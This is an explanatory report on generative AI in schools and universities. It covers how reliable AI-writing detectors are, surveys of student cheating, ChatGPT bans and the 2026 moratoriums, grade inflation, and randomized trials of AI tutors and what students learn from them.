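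Detectors flag many more texts when the editing is heavier. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a Google model rewrite the abstracts of published papers to improve the prose. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten versions of these and GPTZero flagged 38%. In *Response to “ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection”*, Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025) tried something similar with letters to a medical journal. Detectors flagged 75–85% of the polished letters, whatever the writers' language background.

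The instructions probably explain much of the difference. Karr and colleagues asked for at least some changes, whereas Saha and colleagues told the models to preserve structure and meaning and discarded reviews that had grown by more than a quarter. A flag on a thoroughly rewritten abstract is partly correct, because a model chose many of the words. But if the rules allowed the rewriting, a teacher who takes the flag to mean that the student wrote nothing is making a false accusation.

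Someone who wants to cheat can pay for a "humaniser", a program that rewords machine text to evade detectors. These programs can work, but not reliably. Karr and colleagues put their machine-written and rewritten abstracts through one called Undetectable AI, and the two detectors then flagged no more than 4%. But when Saha and colleagues used the same service on wholly machine-written reviews, GPTZero still labelled 87% as AI-written, while Pangram labelled 45% as AI-written and another 48% as "mixed".

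### Can people tell without software?

Teachers and admissions officers often rely on their own impression. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge up to 100 essays each, half of which GPTZero had classed as AI-written. Given one essay of each kind, the officers would have rated the one classed as AI-written as more suspicious about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. They also gave lower quality marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers allowed for differences in the writing. A mistaken suspicion can therefore hurt an applicant's chances even if no one accuses them of using AI.

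According to Jabarian and Imas, people who know AI writing well can recognise it, but there aren't enough of them to read everything.

### How many flags are right?

A teacher looking at a flagged essay needs to know how likely the flag is to be right. That depends on the detector's error rates and also on how many of the essays are machine-written in the first place, known as the base rate:

share of flags that are right = correct flags / (correct flags + wrong flags).

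Suppose models wrote 100 of 1,000 essays and people wrote the other 900. The table compares two detectors, one with the same error rates as OpenAI's 2023 classifier and the other about as good as the best detectors of 2026.

| Detector | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 26%, wrongly flags 9% | 26 | 81 | 24% |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 99 | 4.5 | 96% |

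The 2023 classifier would flag 107 essays, 81 of them written by the students themselves, and would miss 74 machine-written essays.

Even the better detector's flags become less reliable when cheating is rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 essays were machine-written, it would produce about ten correct flags and five wrong ones, so only two thirds would be right. Permitted editing also makes its flags less reliable. If 100 essays were machine-written, as before, but the other 900 students had all lightly polished their drafts with a chatbot, the detector might flag 3% of those drafts. That would add up to 27 wrong flags, and the share of flags that were right would fall from 96% to 79%.

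### What a flag can prove against a student

A plagiarism checker can show the passage that a student copied, so the teacher and student can compare the two texts. An AI detector gives a label and a score but no evidence that anyone can check, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* points out. The score isn't the probability that the student cheated, because it doesn't account for how common cheating is.

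A high-confidence flag from one of the best detectors is fairly strong evidence that a model chose much of the wording. It doesn't show whether the ideas are the student's, how much the student drafted before using the chatbot, or whether the student broke a rule. The lack of a flag proves little, since machine text can evade detection if the model imitates a person's style or a "humaniser" tool rewords the output.

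Students accused of using AI may find it hard to clear themselves. The Hawk, the student newspaper of Saint Joseph's University in Philadelphia, reported on a student whose essay Turnitin had flagged. She insisted that she hadn't used AI, but her professor told her to revise the essay as her own work. Janco, who helped her, said that she "had to rewrite it for no reason" and that there was no standard procedure for such cases. The university later removed the detector. Vanderbilt University cited press reports of false accusations at other universities, including a June 2023 Rolling Stone article headlined "She Was Falsely Accused of Cheating With AI". Anecdotal evidence also suggests that both people and detectors mistake autistic students' writing for AI, though this has been studied much less than the bias against non-native writers.

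*AI detectors and the fairness gap*, by Do, who runs an education technology company, argues that a detector's score can justify a closer look but never a verdict, and that the burden of proof shouldn't fall on the student. It recommends looking at drafts and version history and asking students to talk through their argument. An invented reference is also better evidence than a score, but it may only show that the student used a chatbot to look for sources. A conversation can show whether students understand what they handed in, but a student who has carefully studied a machine-written essay may also be able to explain it well.

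## How did schools and universities respond, and did cheating rise?

Several large American school districts blocked ChatGPT within weeks of its release, and the two largest softened their positions within months. In surveys that used the same questions before and after the release, American high school students reported about as much cheating afterward as before. But marks have since risen in university courses that rely on homework, in a pattern that suggests students are using AI for some of the work.

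### Who said they used it, and for what

The earliest large survey came from the Walton Family Foundation, an American charity that funds education projects. In February 2023 its pollsters surveyed roughly 1,000 teachers and 1,000 students aged 12 to 17. They found that 51% of teachers had already used ChatGPT, while 33% of students had used it for school.

Pew surveyed teenagers that autumn and found a much lower figure. Piedmont Exedra's *High school cheating increase from ChatGPT?* (2024) reports that about 19% of those who had heard of ChatGPT had used it for schoolwork. That is about 13% of all teenagers, because about a third had never heard of it.

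The best-known survey series on university students is by the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a British think tank. It surveyed 1,250 undergraduates in November 2023 and found that the most common use of AI was having a concept explained (36%). *New Research* (College Board, 2025) describes a later survey of American high school students by the College Board, which runs the SAT admissions test. Pew's latest survey of teenagers is *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026).

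| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walton, February 2023 | US students aged 12–17 | ChatGPT for school | 33% |
| Pew, autumn 2023 | US teenagers aged 13–17 | ChatGPT for schoolwork | 13% |
| HEPI, November 2023 | UK undergraduates | Any AI tool | 66% |
| HEPI, November 2023 | UK undergraduates | Generative AI to prepare assessed work | 53% |
| HEPI, November 2023 | UK undergraduates | AI text put into assessed work unedited | 5% |
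| College Board, 2025 | US high school students | Any generative AI tool for schoolwork | 84% |
| Pew, autumn 2025 | US teenagers aged 13–17 | Chatbots for schoolwork | 54% |

The three HEPI rows come from the same students, so the range from 66% to 5% is due to the wording alone. Differences in recruitment probably explain much of the gap between Walton and Pew. Pew reaches teenagers through parents who belong to a standing panel, while polls that rely on volunteers tend to attract people who like new technology. The College Board's figure is higher partly because it asked a broader question and left out teenagers still in middle school.

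Use has grown a great deal on any of these measures. The New York Times' *More Than Half of Teens Use Chatbots for Schoolwork* (2026) reports that Pew's figure doubled from 13% in 2023 to 26% in 2024, then doubled again. The second doubling is somewhat exaggerated because the earlier surveys asked only about ChatGPT. The Decoder's *95% of UK students now use AI* reports that 95% of British undergraduates used AI in some form by December 2025.

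### The bans of 2023

Los Angeles, the second-largest school district in the United States, banned ChatGPT in December 2022. New York City, the largest, blocked it on school devices and networks in January 2023, and other districts followed, among them Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland. A spokesperson for New York's education department said that quick answers don't build critical thinking and that the program's content might be unsafe or wrong. The block didn't cover phones or home computers, which students use for much of their homework.

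In May 2023 the city's schools chancellor, David Banks, changed course. He wrote that the initial fearful reaction had overlooked what the technology could do for students and teachers, and that students would need to understand it in their future work. By August, Los Angeles was also considering a more permissive policy, according to *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026).

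Universities varied just as much. In January 2023, Sciences Po in Paris banned students from using ChatGPT for written work or presentations without a teacher's supervision, with expulsion as the heaviest penalty. A large public university in Texas made no general rule and let its lecturers decide. Igor Chirikov, an education researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, analysed materials from more than 30,000 courses at the Texas university. Times Higher Education's *Academics moving away from outright bans of AI, study finds* (2026) reports that many lecturers began with strict bans and later allowed AI for certain tasks.

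### The same questions before and after

Victor Lee and Denise Pope's group at Stanford had surveyed high schools about cheating for years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so it had earlier figures to compare with later ones. *Cheating in the age of generative AI* (2024), by Lee, Pope and their colleagues, compares anonymous answers from three high schools before and after the release. Cheating overall stayed relatively stable, though the trend differed somewhat between types of cheating.

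In the surveys, students report whether they did particular things in the past month, such as copying material word for word or looking at someone else's answers in a test, rather than whether they cheat. In an interview published by the Stanford Graduate School of Education in October 2023, Lee and Pope said that 60% to 70% of students usually reported at least one such act, and that the 2023 figures were the same or slightly lower. Pope thought the answers were fairly honest because students in follow-up discussions found the numbers realistic or too low.

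A follow-up, *Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 4,354 students at six schools a year and a half after ChatGPT's release and again found no change in the overall pattern. Challenge Success, the Stanford-affiliated nonprofit that runs the surveys, has since published results up to autumn 2025 in *When AI Replaces the Friend Who “Helped” With Chemistry Homework* (2026). Since early 2024, students have reported slightly more unauthorised use of chatbots, but less copying of homework and less working together when told to work alone. Some of them may have switched from asking classmates for help to asking a chatbot.

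These surveys are good evidence that ChatGPT did not turn large numbers of honest students into cheats in its first year or two, but weaker evidence about how much work students do themselves. In a count of students who cheated at least once, a student who copied one chemistry worksheet in a month of 2022 counts the same as one who had ChatGPT write four essays in a month of 2025. The later Challenge Success figures help because they are averages of how often students do each thing, but the question about chatbots has no equivalent from before 2024. The early comparison also covers only three schools.

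### What counts as cheating?

Most students in the three-school study thought that a chatbot shouldn't produce a whole paper or assignment, but there was support for using one to get started or to explain new concepts. Pope pointed out that schools had never counted help from a parent or tutor as cheating, and students wondered why ChatGPT should be different.

Among teenagers who use AI for schoolwork, 63% told Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit, that they get answers from it, and 77% said they get help without being given the answer. These figures add up to 140%, so at least 40% of these teenagers do both.

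Rules also differ between courses, so using AI to tidy up an essay may be allowed in one class and banned in another. Grammar checkers and search engines now include AI, so some students may break a rule without realising it and would not report it in a survey about "cheating with AI".

Chirikov and colleagues surveyed more than 95,000 undergraduates at 20 American public universities in spring 2024. Their study, published in *Science* in May 2026, is the largest of university students so far. About two thirds of the students used generative AI, and at least 9% of those users had cheated with it, or roughly 6% of all the students. The share who had cheated was 26% among daily users and 7% among monthly users. Chirikov told Kapoor in an interview for the University of California that this doesn't show that frequent use leads to cheating, because students inclined to cheat may use AI more.

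A British survey reported by Times Higher Education in *Universities need to ‘redefine cheating’ in age of AI* (2025) found a higher rate: 22% of students admitted using AI to cheat in the past year. The later date probably explains some of the difference. Times Higher Education (2026) notes that models introduced from September 2024 could do tasks that teachers had thought were safe from AI, so students in the *Science* study had much weaker tools.

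People also hide what they do. Researchers can partly get round this with indirect questions, as the *Science* study did. One common method works like this:

1. A random half of the respondents see a list of harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle".
2. The other half see the same list with "I have used AI to cheat" added.
3. Everyone reports how many statements are true of them, but not which ones.

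If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.2, about 20% have cheated, though no individual has admitted it. A Japanese study found nearly three times as much cheating with ChatGPT through indirect questions as through direct ones, according to *Research* in The Cheat Sheet, a newsletter about academic cheating. If British students were equally reluctant to admit cheating, the true share would be close to two thirds instead of that 22%, but the Japanese ratio may not apply elsewhere.

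Students' impressions of one another are even less reliable. In Pew's 2025 survey, 59% of teenagers said students at their school used chatbots to cheat at least somewhat often. Teenagers could give that answer whether most students at their school cheat this way or everybody knows about the same few who do.

### What happened to marks

A second study of the Texas university, *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (Chirikov, 2026), used marks, which don't depend on whether students admit anything. It analysed about 507,000 enrolments in 319 courses that ran every autumn from 2018 to 2025, comparing courses where ChatGPT could do much of the work with courses where it couldn't.

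1. A language model read each course's syllabus from August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, and listed what students had to do. The share of writing and coding tasks measured how exposed the course was to AI. The average was 24%.
2. Chirikov compared the change in the share of A grades after 2022 between more and less exposed courses. Before 2022, that share had followed similar trends in both.
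3. He then split the courses by how much of the final grade came from unsupervised work done at home. The dividing line was 30%.

The share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points more in courses made up entirely of writing and coding than in courses with neither. For a course with the average share of writing and coding, 24%, this implies an extra rise of about 3 points (0.24 × 13). Across all the courses, the share of A grades rose from 44% in autumn 2022 to 48% in autumn 2025.

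In courses where homework counted for little, exposure to AI made almost no difference to the share of A grades. Where homework counted for more, the effect was 16 points larger, with a margin of error from about 4 to 29. If AI had helped students learn more, or if better students had started choosing these courses, grades should also have risen in courses that rely on supervised exams. Chirikov concludes that AI was doing work in place of students.

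An Israeli study by Hausman and others, which Chirikov cites, supports the same conclusion. It compared the same students' grades in courses with take-home work and courses with in-class exams. After ChatGPT's release, grades in the take-home courses rose and varied less.

Neither result measures cheating, because Chirikov couldn't see who used AI and some lecturers allowed it. But an A earned with AI's help is a less reliable sign to employers that a graduate can write, whether or not the lecturer allowed the help. The results are also consistent with the high school surveys. Grades can rise without more students cheating if those who already cheat use AI for more of their work, or if honest students use it in ways their lecturers allow.

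### Which assessments still work?

Because AI detectors can't reliably prove who wrote an essay, teachers have tried four main alternatives: changing the assignment, supervising the writing, examining students orally and asking them to declare their use of AI.

Changing the assignment has worked least well. Oxford University Department of Education's *How to encourage academic integrity in the age of generative AI* says research offered useful ways to make assignments harder for ChatGPT, but only "for a brief period". One popular idea was the "authentic" assessment, which imitates a task from working life, such as a report for a client. *The Impact Of Generative AI On Academic Integrity Of Authentic Assessments* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI-written assessments of this kind got past experienced academics. Suspicious markers both missed AI work and wrongly flagged human work.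 Unsupervised online exams offer no protection either. When University of Reading researchers submitted AI-written answers to such exams, markers missed 94% of them.

Supervised writing has the best evidence behind it, since the rise in A grades in Texas hardly appeared in courses with little homework. But a two-hour exam can't test whether a student can research a question for six weeks, revise a long argument or build a working program. Chirikov warns that if universities rely on supervised exams alone, they may stop testing much of what they set out to teach.

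The evidence on oral exams is thinner. Chirikov found no rise in grades linked to the share of oral presentations in a course, which is encouraging. But presentations are only a rough guide to oral exams, because students can prepare them with a chatbot, whereas an examiner's follow-up questions make an oral exam hard to fake. Oral exams also take a lot of staff time. At 20 minutes per student, a course of 199 students, the average size in the Texas study, would need about 66 hours of examining.

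Asking students to declare their AI use takes little effort and lets teachers permit some kinds of help, but it depends on honesty. Few of the flagged articles in the medical journal mentioned earlier disclosed AI use, and students who fear a lower mark have at least as much reason not to disclose it.

### The moratoriums of 2026

In March 2026, New York City's schools proposed a traffic-light system that would have left most decisions about students' use of AI to individual teachers. Parents and teachers objected. Bamberger reports in *NYC parents tell Mayor Mamdani* that a petition with more than 2,200 signatures cited risks to privacy, cognitive development, creativity and the environment. More than half the city council asked for a pause. The chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that the draft had "missed the mark".

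The city went much further on 2 September, when it announced a one-year moratorium on student use of generative AI up to eighth grade (about age 14). The moratorium covers nearly 600,000 children, or two thirds of those in the system (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). High schools may use generative AI in limited ways, for topics such as career readiness. Gould reports exceptions for assistive technology used by disabled students and those learning English (*NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*, 2026). Teachers may still plan lessons with approved tools, but may not use AI to grade work or counsel a student in crisis, according to Taitt (*No AI until high school*).

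The same week, Los Angeles blocked all generative AI tools on the laptops and tablets it gives students, which surprised even its school board (Dale, 2026, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*). That moratorium also lasts a year and covers about 378,000 students of all ages. Two years earlier, the district had launched its own AI platform for students, called Ed, which failed.

Some of New York's reasons had hardly changed since 2023. New York City Public Schools warns in its guidance that generative AI can be inaccurate or biased and can let students "bypass thinking they need to do themselves". But at the press conference, the mayor, Zohran Mamdani, put more weight on protecting childhood and the relationship between teacher and student, and on "refusing to surrender our classrooms to profit motives" (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). The policy also limited screen time.

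The emphasis changed partly because the rules now cover more. In January 2023 the city was blocking a single website that could write homework. By 2026, companies were selling schools AI tutors and other software with generative AI built in, and the moratorium applies to all of it, including companion chatbots. The city was persuaded in May 2023 that students will need to understand AI at work, but that argument is now reflected mainly in the exception for high schools.

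Unlike these two districts, most others in the United States allow some student use. Chirikov thinks a complete ban is unproductive at universities because students will use AI anyway. Blocking AI on school equipment has much the same limits as in 2023, but far more teenagers now use chatbots for homework. In Pew's 2025 survey, 10% said they did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, 21% some of it and 23% a little. At least four in ten had used one to research a topic or solve maths problems, and 35% to edit their own writing. About a quarter of all teenagers found chatbots extremely or very helpful for schoolwork.

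## Do students learn more when they use ChatGPT?

Students usually produce better work when a chatbot helps them, but they don't always know more afterwards. Homework marks can't distinguish better work from more learning, so the rise in A grades at the Texas university isn't evidence that students learned more. To measure learning, researchers have to test students without the chatbot. On such tests, students have tended to do worse after using a chatbot that gave them answers, and have often done better after lessons that teachers built around one.

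### A chatbot in Turkish maths lessons

The best-known experiment took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested two chatbots on nearly a thousand students in grades 9 to 11. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, all in the same format, on topics it had already covered.

1. The teacher went over the topic and solved an example or two on the board.
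2. Students worked through practice problems with their notes and textbook. Some classes also had laptops with a chatbot, and staff made sure that students used no other website.
3. Students took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions. Some classes had no chatbot. Others had "GPT Base", which was GPT-4 in an interface like ChatGPT's, instructed to help the student solve the problem. The rest had "GPT Tutor", the same model instructed to give hints but never the full solution. GPT Tutor also had a teacher-written correct answer and list of common mistakes for each problem.

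The average marks below come from the working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, after adjustment for students' earlier grades and other differences.

| Condition | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chatbot (GPT Base) | 42% | 27% |
| Hints only (GPT Tutor) | 65% | 32% |

Students with the plain chatbot scored about 50% higher than the control group in practice but 17% lower on the exam, a gap of about five marks in 100, or 0.2 standard deviations. Students with the hint-only chatbot scored more than twice as high as the control group in practice but no better on the exam.

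The students misjudged how they had done. Those who used the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those who used the hint-only one overestimated how well they had done on the exam. Students' own reports that ChatGPT helps them learn are therefore weak evidence.

The exam came straight after practice, so the experiment can't show what students remembered a month later. Practice marks counted towards their final grades, which gave them a reason to get the right answer however they could. Homework often creates the same incentive, so this probably makes the result more relevant to ordinary use.

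### Did students copy, or did wrong answers mislead them?

The researchers asked GPT Base, which used GPT-4, the students' most common question, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of 57 problems. It was right only 51% of the time. Students could have done badly on the exam because they had learned its mistakes, or because they had copied its answers and learned nothing.

Bastani and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by comparing problems the chatbot often got wrong with problems it rarely got wrong. Students got lower practice marks on problems where its reasoning was often faulty, but they did not do measurably worse on the matching exam problems. They also missed its arithmetic errors about as often as its faulty reasoning, although high school students who had read the solutions should have caught more of the arithmetic errors. Both results suggest that students were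 copying the chatbot's answers.

The students' messages also suggest this. Students with the plain chatbot mostly just asked for the answer, while those with the hint-only version sent more messages, spent 13% more time with it, and became more likely to offer their own attempts over the four sessions.

Unlike the other chatbot, GPT Tutor gave hints and had the teachers' correct solutions. Together, these differences removed nearly all of the harm, but the experiment can't show how much of this was due to the hints.

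### Giving up sooner

A later set of experiments avoided the problem of wrong answers. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave American adults a series of fraction problems. A randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, with each problem and its correct solution already loaded, so they could get the answer by typing "answer?". After about a dozen problems the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.

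In the first experiment, participants who had been given the AI solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%. The researchers acknowledge that this gap overstates the effect. They had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed weak participants from the control group, but weak participants with the AI easily met that threshold. About a quarter of the control group was excluded from the analysis, compared with only 3% of the AI group.

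The second experiment, which analysed 585 people, used a short test beforehand to decide whom to exclude. The gap in correct answers shrank to six percentage points, or 0.2 standard deviations: people who had used AI got 71% right, against 77% for those who hadn't. The AI group also skipped more questions, 10% against 7%, but that difference could easily be chance. The evidence that AI help lowers unaided performance is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes people give up.

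How people used the AI seemed to matter. Those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who said they had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group, which had no AI. People who had access to the AI but said they hadn't used it solved 89%. More able or more determined people probably chose to do without it, and the same kind of difference may explain part of the gap between those who asked for hints and those who asked for answers.

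These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and participants earned nothing for correct answers. They show a short-term downside to handing practice over to AI, but detecting any lasting loss of ability would take a much longer study.

### The MIT brain recordings

*Your Brain on ChatGPT*, released in 2025 by Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the most widely publicised study in this area. It used scalp electrodes to record the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. People using ChatGPT showed the weakest connections between brain regions and had the most trouble quoting from the essays they had just written.

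This is not evidence that ChatGPT damages the brain, though many readers took it that way. A person who lets a program write an essay has less to do, so one would expect less brain activity during the task. Liu, Christian and colleagues list the study among those limited by small samples, and only 18 people returned for the fourth session, which tested for lasting effects. In that session, the ChatGPT users and the unaided writers switched conditions. The unaided writers had by then done the task alone three times, while the ChatGPT users were doing it alone for the first time, so practice could explain some of the difference. The trouble with quoting is easier to interpret, and it fits the evidence from Turkey that students copied.

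### Trials in which students learned more

Harvard students learned more from an AI tutor than in class in a trial published as *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025). Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller ran the trial in autumn 2023 with 194 students on a physics course for life scientists, according to Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024). Each student took one lesson with the AI tutor and another in an "active learning" class, where students first work on problems together and the lecturer then gives feedback. On a test straight after the lesson, students had gained about twice as much from the AI tutor.

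That tutor was purpose-built and ran on a language model. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reports that Kestin gave it the feedback notes he had prepared for his own class and set it up to make students try a problem before it revealed the answer. The comparison was demanding because it was with active learning, which is more effective than an ordinary lecture. But the trial covered only two lessons at a highly selective university, and the students were not tested later to see whether the advantage lasted.

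The World Bank tested a general-purpose chatbot in a purpose-built after-school programme in Nigeria. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) studied first-year senior secondary students who used Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, to practise English for six weeks. Teachers led them through the sessions (Vota, 2025). Students in the programme scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those outside it on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, and 0.23 standard deviations higher in English alone.

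The comparison group had no after-school sessions, so some of the gain may be due to six weeks of extra English with a teacher. The trial didn't test whether the same sessions without Copilot would have worked as well.

Google's trial in Sierra Leone, described in *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), is better on this point because students used the chatbot in place of some ordinary lessons. The trial included 1,763 students in 48 maths classes at 12 junior secondary schools. For eight weeks in late 2025, a randomly chosen half of the classes spent about half their maths lessons using Guided Learning, a setting that makes Google's chatbot Gemini ask questions and give hints before it gives answers. Teachers set the goals and wrote opening prompts, students worked in pairs on a shared device, and the class then discussed what it had learned. Teachers in both groups had the same training, and an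 outside organisation set the tests.

The classes with Gemini finished 0.26 standard deviations ahead, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The margin of error runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026), equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. This implies that students in low- and middle-income countries typically gain only 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations in a year, which is why an eight-week gain can equal more than a year of progress.

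Chatbots have also matched human tutors. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that British students whose human tutors reviewed and sent messages drafted by LearnLM, a Google model, did at least as well as students tutored by people alone. The tutors approved the vast majority of the drafts without changes. However, the students thought they were talking only to a person, and they might put less effort into replying to a machine. *StudentBench* (2026) reports equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring on material for the GRE, an American test for graduate school.

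*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a trial of AI tools that the instructors of 55 science, technology and mathematics classes built for their own courses. The trial included 7,200 students and ran from spring 2025 to spring 2026. On the whole, students with the tools learned more. Because the tools differed widely, this is better evidence for letting instructors adapt AI to a course than for any one product.

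An ordinary chatbot can help too. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay under supervision, some with off-the-shelf AI and some without. Students with AI did better on an unaided test immediately afterwards and kept a smaller advantage a week later. The advantage lasted among those who had used the AI as a tutor but faded among those who had let it write for them. Students chose how to use the AI, so this contrast may partly reflect differences between the students.

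The results may differ from Turkey's because Contractor and Reyes tested knowledge of a topic, which a student can pick up by reading a good explanation, while solving equations takes practice. Students with AI did spend less time writing and more time reading and looking things up. But *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combined earlier studies, found no reliable difference in the effect between tasks that involve solving problems and those that involve acquiring knowledge, or between older and newer versions of ChatGPT.

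### Trials in which the tutor made little difference

Brookings' *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* reports substantial gains in all the tutoring studies it lists. Results have been more mixed in trials where a school provided a tutor and let students decide how much to use it.

Khanmigo is a tutor from Khan Academy, an American nonprofit that offers free online lessons. It runs on OpenAI's technology and gives hints and questions instead of answers. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested it over two school years in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where students who were behind in maths already had daily remedial sessions. In randomly chosen grades, these students spent the sessions practising on Khan Academy with Khanmigo, while the other grades continued with teachers, worksheets or other maths software.

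The programme raised maths scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. That is close to what earlier research predicts for Khan Academy practice without any AI, so the tutor may have added nothing. Students hardly talked to it:

- Nearly all (96%) tried it at least once, but the typical student sent no messages on two thirds of the days they practised.
- The typical student asked for its help in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.
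- Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Khan, prefers a larger figure from the same paper, an estimated effect of 0.14 standard deviations for a full year of active participation. That is a fair measure of the programme for students who stay in it, at a cost of about $15 each per year, but it still combines the effects of the practice and the tutor. Oreopoulos told the education news site Chalkbeat that the tutor is ready for a "keen, engaged student", but that most students don't use it that way.

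Younger children used AI tutors even less. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) describes two trials of a reading program in American elementary schools. Although the schools had set time aside for the program, nearly half of the children working independently never opened it, and the others averaged two to five minutes a week. Human helpers raised weekly use by one to four minutes but did not improve the children's reading.

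### The Maryland trial

The worst result comes from a University of Maryland study, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose half of 30 instructors to add a chatbot to their courses in autumn 2025. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o and drew on course materials the instructor selected. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had access to the chatbot. Participation in online course activities, such as quizzes and discussions, was 0.90 standard deviations lower.

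It is hard to see how the chatbot itself could have done this, since only about 15% of the students who had access ever opened it. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, thinks that fact alone is nearly enough to dismiss the result. Across all the courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower. If only the users' grades had fallen, the average fall per user would have been

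0.29 / 0.15 ≈ 1.9 standard deviations,

enough to take an average student to the bottom 3% of the class. And about 40% of the users had opened the chatbot for only a single session.

Some other difference between the courses probably explains at least part of the gap. With 15 instructors on each side, a few strict markers or demanding courses could shift the average, and the result for all courses is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Offering an official chatbot might also have changed the behaviour of students who never opened it, for example if they took it as permission to use ChatGPT for their coursework. Students in both groups could use ChatGPT anyway, so the trial did not compare students who had AI with students who had none. It also did not test the effect of hints, because the chatbot gave direct answers unless instructors changed the setting, and only two had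 it in tutor mode at the end of term.

The same lead researcher, Jing Liu, also studied Goblins, a maths practice site with an AI tutor, in Arizona. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that middle school students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less. The students were not randomly assigned, and keener students may have practised more. But half of the 6,000 students reached two problems a week, which is unusual for educational software. Teachers chose the problems, and students could talk aloud to a cartoon version of their own teacher.

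### Why the results differ

The trials tested different things against different alternatives. Effects in the table are in standard deviations.

| Trial | Students with AI had | Comparison group had | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, Turkey | Plain chatbot for maths practice | The same practice, no chatbot | −0.2 |
| Bastani and colleagues, Turkey | Hint-only chatbot for maths practice | The same practice, no chatbot | about 0 |
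| Liu, Christian and colleagues, second experiment | Chatbot with correct answers | The same problems, no help | −0.2 |
| De Simone and colleagues, Nigeria | Teacher-led sessions after school | No extra sessions | +0.31 |
| Google, Sierra Leone | Teacher-led use in half of maths lessons | Ordinary maths lessons | +0.26 |
| Oreopoulos and Low, Tennessee | Khan Academy with optional tutor | Usual remedial maths | +0.06 to +0.08 |
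| Liu, Sweet and colleagues, Maryland | Optional chatbot on the course site | Similar courses without it | −0.29 to −0.37 |

The results differ partly because the comparison groups differ. A program looks better when compared with nothing than with a good alternative, which makes the Nigerian result look stronger and the Tennessee one weaker. The control students in Tennessee had daily remedial teaching and often used other maths software. Oreopoulos and Low note that maths software without AI typically raises scores by 0.05 to 0.20 standard deviations, and human tutoring by about 0.3.

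Withholding answers seems to prevent harm to learning, but it doesn't guarantee that students learn more. The hint-only chatbot in Turkey didn't change exam marks, and students mostly didn't read Khanmigo's hints. Hints are useful only to students who want to solve the problem, and many just want to finish it. In a survey of American science and engineering students cited in *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026), 54% used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut to the answer.

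Teachers can change what students want from a chatbot, but being in the room isn't enough, since staff were also present in Turkey and in the Tennessee sessions. In Sierra Leone, teachers had planned the lesson around the chatbot, and students knew that a class discussion would follow. Those students focused on getting direct answers in only 5% of conversations. In Maryland, where students mostly used the chatbot alone, about 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for comments on the student's own work.

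When a programme adds study time, as in Nigeria, the extra hours may explain some of the learning. AI help can also take up practice time. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, an experiment with more than 6,000 middle school students in the same Tennessee district, students with AI support attempted fewer questions than those with ordinary software but answered a higher share of them correctly. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much they remember later, and few trials have tested students even a week afterwards.

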